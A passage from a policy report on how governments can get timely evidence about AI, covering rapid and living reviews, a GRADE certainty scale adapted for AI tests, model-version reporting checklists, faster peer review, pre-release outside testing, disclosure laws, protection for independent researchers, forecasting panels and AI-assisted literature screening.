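Few studies directly compare rapid reviews with full ones, but their results are fairly reassuring. *Methods for Developing Evidence Reviews in Short Periods of Time*, a study for the World Health Organization, found nine such comparisons, in which the conclusions were generally similar. Major differences arose when the two reviews drew on different sources. Marshall and colleagues describe a separate comparison of 16 pairs of reviews on the same topics, in which two of the rapid reviews reached importantly different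 conclusions from the full ones. That rate, 12.5%, is slightly above the 10% risk of a wrong answer that the median respondent would tolerate in *Trading certainty for speed*, a survey of 556 policymakers and guideline developers.

The choice of shortcut matters a great deal. Marshall and colleagues recalculated the main result of 2,512 Cochrane reviews after removing the studies that each shortcut would have missed. Searching only PubMed, the main free medical database, changed the estimated effect by at least 5%, or removed all the data, in 19% of reviews. Using only the largest trial changed the estimate by 30% or more in a third of reviews. Ignoring studies more than five years old left almost half of the reviews with no studies.

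These shortcuts need adapting for reviews of AI research. PubMed leaves out most AI research, and much of the newest evidence is in preprints and company documents, which a quick database search can miss. Limiting a search by date is one of the worst shortcuts in medicine, but it makes more sense for AI because a review of what current models can do has to exclude old models anyway. The review should exclude them by model version and test date rather than publication date, because a new paper may test an old model.

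### Duplicated and abandoned reviews

Researchers responded to COVID-19 with a large number of reviews, many of which repeated one another. PROSPERO is a public register where researchers record planned reviews, partly so that others can avoid duplicating them. Beresford, Walker and Stewart (2022), in *Extent and nature of duplication in PROSPERO using COVID-19-related registrations*, examined 1,054 planned reviews and found that 138 covered much the same question as one already registered. Fourteen of the duplicates were about hydroxychloroquine.

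The register did not prevent duplicate reviews because researchers could ignore what they found there. For 85 of the 138 duplicates, researchers had told PROSPERO that their review was not similar to any other. Some later said they had seen the earlier reviews but considered their own different.

Many of the early reviews were also poor. *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19) pandemic* assessed the first 18 systematic reviews on the disease and rated confidence in all of them "critically low". *Duplication and nonregistration of COVID‐19 systematic reviews* found as many as ten published reviews of hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine within four months, and rated all but one of the reviews in its sample as low or critically low quality. In under six months, researchers published more reviews than original studies on the narrow question of how COVID-19 appears in scans of children. According to *Assessment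 of Duplicate Evidence in Systematic Reviews of Imaging Findings*, none of those reviews included every study.

Living reviews should have reduced the duplication, since one team can update its review instead of others starting again. Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, counted 97 living reviews on COVID-19 by November 2022. But De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, found that 13 of Cochrane's 25 living reviews had never been updated by June 2023, and only four had been updated more than once. They also checked 16 reviews of treatment or prevention that were still officially "living" against a list of 241 relevant trials, and found that 119 of the trials were missing from the reviews.

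The teams stopped because funding ended, doctors went back to their normal work, and Cochrane's editors slowed down. Within three months of receiving them, Cochrane published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 but none of the 13 submitted later. Most of the authors interviewed thought their conclusions still held. They may have been right, but the conclusions changed in six of the 12 reviews that were updated.

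An abandoned living review can mislead people more than an ordinary review, because "living" implies that someone is still watching for new studies. Only one of the 20 reviews still in living mode gave readers access to evidence found after publication. A short status line would have helped, such as "Last search 1 June; four new trials; conclusion unchanged". The International AI Safety Report has no such line. A funder could pay one team to maintain a living review of each AI question, require a status line every month and set a date for closing the review.

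### Rating certainty with GRADE

Reviewers also have to tell readers how far to trust the answer. GRADE, the scale that Cochrane uses, has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* that reviewers rate each outcome separately, because one set of studies can give strong evidence about one outcome and weak evidence about another. Trials start at high and observational studies at low, according to *Assessing certainty of evidence*, guidance from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five problems, and can also raise it, most often for observational studies with a very large effect.

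The right-hand column below suggests how each problem would appear in a test of AI.

| Problem | Example in medicine | Equivalent in a test of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of bias | Staff who judge the outcome know who took the drug | The developer chose the settings, or the model had seen the answers in training |
| Inconsistency | Trials disagree and nobody can explain why | The result changes with small changes in wording |
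| Indirectness | The trial patients differ from the patients in question | The study tested an older or cheaper model, or an artificial task |
| Imprecision | Too few patients | Too few tasks, or only one run of each |
| Publication bias | Disappointing trials stay unpublished | Companies keep awkward results private |

Schünemann and colleagues give the example of compression stockings on long flights. High-certainty evidence showed that the stockings reduced symptomless blood clots in the deep veins from about ten per 1,000 lower-risk passengers to one. They also seemed to more than halve clots in veins near the skin, but the certainty was only moderate because the data could not rule out a small increase. The evidence that they reduced swelling had low certainty because nobody had validated the scale and the people using it knew who had worn stockings.

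*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) adapts GRADE to machine learning in a review of methods for deciding how much computing a task needs. It rates the certainty of every claim that one family of methods outperformed another as low or very low, largely because researchers had chosen their own points of comparison. These ratings are probably fair, but a scale that rates almost everything low does not help an official choose between studies.

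A version of GRADE for AI should give evidence a high starting level if the testers fixed the tasks and settings in advance and had no stake in the result, rather than for randomisation, which matters less when a computer can give two models identical tasks. Each rating should also expire on a set date or when a major new model comes out. GRADE is designed for average effects, but some AI claims need only one good example. For instance, a single observed break-in to a well-defended system is enough to show that a model can do it.

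The large laboratory trial of novices shows what a rating could add. Its evidence would start at high certainty because the trial assigned people at random. It would drop one level for imprecision, because the range around the estimate was too wide to show whether AI helped, and another for indirectness if the question were about 2026 models. "Low certainty about whether AI helps" is a much better guide for a minister than "a randomised trial found no significant effect".

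### Better labels

Nobody can rate a study's indirectness without knowing which model it tested, when and how. Gringras and Salahshoor found these details missing from most of the papers they audited, and they propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI.

| Group | What the paper should state |
| --- | --- |
| The model | 1. Exact version<br>2. Provider and means of access<br>3. Dates of testing |
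| The comparison | 4. The model's tier within its family, and why the researchers chose it<br>5. Whether the claim concerns the best available AI, a product in use or one tier of model<br>6. What they compared it with |
| The settings | 7. Whether reasoning mode was on<br>8. How much reasoning they allowed<br>9. Tools and search<br>10. Other software around the model<br>11. How they wrote the prompts |
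| The conclusions | 12. Sampling settings and number of runs<br>13. Whether the conclusions match the evidence |

Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that journals reject without review any paper that fails items 1, 5 or 7 (where item 7 applies). A paper could meet all three in about two sentences. But the checklist's separate specification has a different rule, based on items 1 and 3, and they have not yet reconciled the two. The test date should be compulsory under either rule. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether researchers chose an old model or tested a new one and published late, a problem Gringras and Salahshoor had in their own audit.

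No one has shown that the checklist improves research. Gringras and Salahshoor plan another audit for 2028 but acknowledge that it could not by itself show that the checklist caused any improvement. De Wynter found that sections on limitations stay common where conferences require them, which suggests that researchers would at least fill in a compulsory checklist, although a dishonest researcher could do so too.

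Iacono proposes a similar record, called Model Facts, and adds ways to keep a paper current. When a journal accepts a paper, the authors would list newer models and say which conclusions those models might affect. For important claims, they would also choose in advance a small set of the cases most likely to change the conclusion, and rerun those cases on a newer model. This would take far less work than repeating the study, but nobody has tested how well a small rerun predicts the result of a full one.

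Iacono also filled in Model Facts for the AI system that helped produce the paper, and had to leave gaps because ChatGPT showed a product name but not the exact version or default settings. Researchers can label their work fully only if companies give each version a stable, visible identifier.

Gabashvili suggests in *When Technology Outruns Science* that researchers publish the protocol, code, model versions and outputs before formal review, then add corrected versions later. Readers would not have to wait for journal review. If researchers released the material as soon as the tests ended, readers would also avoid part of the delay before submission, which is longer. The study did not test this idea. Most officials can do little with raw outputs, so Gabashvili recommends adding a short plain-language explanation. Some material, such as detailed answers about dangerous viruses, should not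 be public.

### One claim, rewritten

Gringras and Salahshoor imagine an abstract which states that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". The researchers behind it had tested only GPT-4o mini, a cheap model, without tools or web search. With invented dates and results, an accurate version might read:

> Between 2 and 6 March 2026, GPT-4o mini (gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18) named the correct diagnosis in 41 of 100 written cases. It answered each case once, through OpenAI's programming interface, without worked examples, tools or web search. We chose it for its low cost and did not test the stronger models that were available.

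The original version would support a headline about AI in general. The rewritten version would still be useful to a hospital that runs GPT-4o mini, and it would give everyone else a reason to look for a newer study. Another team could also use it to repeat the test on a current model and compare the results directly.

### Faster peer review

A labelled study still needs to be checked. Since 2023 the biology journal *eLife* has reviewed preprints without accepting or rejecting them. Its editors choose which preprints to send to reviewers, then publish the reviews beside the paper with a short assessment that rates the strength of the evidence in standard terms, from "inadequate" to "exceptional". Officials can therefore read the reviewers' doubts, which conventional journals usually keep private.

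Young researchers take a risk by publishing in *eLife*, because many universities use impact factors in hiring and promotion and the journal no longer has one. Clarivate, the company that calculates impact factors, stopped giving *eLife* one because the journal publishes papers whose evidence its reviewers consider weak.

Authors who expect harsh reviews may also never submit. *Rapid Reviews: COVID-19*, which MIT Press launched in 2020, avoided this problem by choosing important preprints itself and asking specialists to review them, whether or not the authors had requested a review. A similar service for AI might have caught the ransomware paper within weeks.

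The machine learning journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* already takes submissions all year and aims to decide in about two months, less than half the time NeurIPS takes. Reviewers ask whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested, but they don't require a major advance. These criteria suit policy evidence well, because a careful repeat of an old test on a new model is useful to a regulator even if it contains no new idea.

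None of these systems creates more reviewers. A journal that asks for reviews in two weeks competes with the large conferences for the same specialists. Paying reviewers would help, and so would limiting fast review to papers that officials are about to use.

### Outside testing before release

When a developer gives a government institute or nonprofit early access to a model, these outside testers can report their findings at or near its public release. This removes the wait that makes most independent research late. The UK AI Security Institute's work on Mythos Preview showed how useful early access can be.

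Testers often have too little time. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025, and warned that its results were preliminary. Short access tends to make models look weaker than they are, because finding the best tools and settings takes time. Gringras and Salahshoor cite METR research in which better settings changed scores on some tasks much more than switching model versions did.

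The developer also decides who gets access and what they may publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment. A stronger arrangement would guarantee testers a minimum testing period and let them publish their main conclusion, whatever it was. Testers should also state how long they had for testing and what the developer withheld.

### Legal duties and deadlines

Companies keep up voluntary disclosure only as long as they find it convenient. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warned that competition may discourage companies from joining safety frameworks, and recommended incentives for following through on the practices they announce. Two state laws and a European code now set deadlines for disclosure.

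| Rule | What large developers publish | What they send to officials | Deadline for reporting incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety plan, with changes explained within 30 days; a summary of risk assessments by the day of release | Summaries of risks from models used inside the company, normally every three months | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
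| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Information about their safety protocols | Incident reports | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice, from July 2025 | Summaries of their safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The full framework, and a report on each model by its release | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious security breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |

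Developers can sign the voluntary EU code and use it to show that they meet their mandatory duties under the AI Act. Those that refuse have to show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

These deadlines are much shorter than Australia's wait to hear about the Medicare breach, but they might not have helped. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe, so a breach with minor effects would probably not count. All three deadlines also start running only when the company learns of the incident or concludes that one has happened.

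California keeps individual incident reports confidential, so the public will see less than officials do. The state is due to publish anonymised summaries from 2027, so it is too early to tell whether SB 53 has produced better evidence. A useful check would be to compare the published risk summaries with what outside testers later find in the same models.

### Protecting independent researchers

Researchers who test a model without the developer's permission can find problems the developer's own tests missed, but they risk losing their accounts or being sued. In the United States, they have only partial legal protection. The Justice Department has said since 2022 that it will not prosecute good-faith security research under the main computer crime law, but companies can still sue, and the policy may not cover someone who tests a chatbot for bias rather than for security flaws. In October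 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the law against bypassing digital locks, partly because it thought the researchers' main problem was companies' terms of service rather than that law.

The EU code goes further. Its signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators they give access to, as long as the evaluators follow rules such as not disrupting the service and disclosing flaws responsibly. The technical protection matters because a researcher whose account has been closed cannot finish the study, even if no one sues.

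Protection for researchers can depend on conduct instead of job titles, so that criminals can't qualify just by calling themselves researchers. To be protected, people would have to report a flaw privately first, leave other people's data alone and keep dangerous details out of print. Companies would still need to offer a way to appeal account bans, preferably to someone outside the company, because they have the most reason to close their critics' accounts.

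### Forecasting panels

When no study exists, officials can ask a panel of experts or experienced forecasters to estimate probabilities. The organiser writes questions that later events will clearly settle. Members answer separately, then read one another's reasons and revise their estimates, and the organiser takes the median. Publishing the answers lets others check the panel's accuracy later.

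Forecasts of AI progress have scored poorly so far. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked early predictions from its 2022 tournament, the source of the extinction estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised. On four measures of AI progress, the specialist forecasters had given the actual results an average probability of about 10%, and the subject experts about 25%. An AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the median forecaster had expected in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

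Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the laboratory trial of novices, greatly overestimating how many people in the AI group would succeed. So officials cannot correct a panel's forecasts by always assuming faster change. Forecasters seem to have underestimated progress on tests and overestimated its effect on practical work, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

Panels are still useful for showing how much informed people disagree, and for establishing in advance what result would surprise them. They are most credible on questions that resolve within months, because members can then build up a track record. Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored soon enough to be useful for this.

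### AI-assisted reviews

AI can shorten a review more than any of the human shortcuts, because most of the work is reading thousands of abstracts to find a few relevant studies. A June 2025 preprint describes otto-SR, a system that uses language models to screen studies and extract data. It kept 96.7% of relevant studies, compared with 81.7% for pairs of human reviewers, and both rejected about 98% of irrelevant ones. It extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for the humans. The researchers used it to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews in two days.

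Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, 100 of them relevant. At those rates, the system would keep about 97 of the relevant studies and 208 irrelevant ones. A person could check those 305 in a few days. The human pair would have to read all 10,000 and would miss about 18 relevant studies. But the system's developers measured these rates on medical reviews, where papers follow standard formats. AI research is less uniform, and much of it appears on company websites.

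Judging what a study claims is harder than finding the study. The language model that Gringras and Salahshoor used to classify abstracts missed many of the claims about AI in general. On a development sample, running the same instructions twice gave the same answer only 88.7% of the time. Gringras and Salahshoor also point out that several models may agree because they share a weakness, so a second model is a poor substitute for a human check.

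Cochrane's rapid review specialists accept AI help with screening and drafting if people verify the results. Their position statement, Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues' *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (2025), informs the advice from Garritty and colleagues. For a government report, verification has to include opening every reference, because many official documents have cited studies that do not exist. Quick reviews could also bring back the duplication of 2020 on a larger scale, since a team that can finish a review in two days has little reason to check whether someone else has already done one.

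### Matching methods to problems

| Method | Delay or weakness it addresses | Who has to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rapid review | Full reviews take more than a year | Governments that commission reviews |
| Living review | Reviews go out of date | Funders, by paying for updates |
| GRADE adapted for AI | Officials cannot tell strong evidence from weak | Research bodies, by agreeing on a scale |
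| VERSIO-AI and Model Facts | Papers omit the model, date or settings | Journals, conferences and funders |
| Dated claims | Results for one model become claims about "AI" | Authors and editors |
| Early versioned releases | Finished results wait for writing and review | Researchers |
| Public review of preprints | Nobody independent has checked a new paper | Journals, and funders who can pay reviewers |
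| Testing before release | Independent results arrive after people adopt the model | Developers, or legislators if developers refuse |
| Publication and incident deadlines | Companies disclose late or not at all | Legislators and regulators |
| Protection for researchers | Fear of bans and lawsuits deters outside tests | Legislators and developers |
| Forecasting panel | No study exists yet | Governments, by asking questions that events will soon settle |
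| AI-assisted review | Screening thousands of papers takes months | Review teams, with people checking the results |
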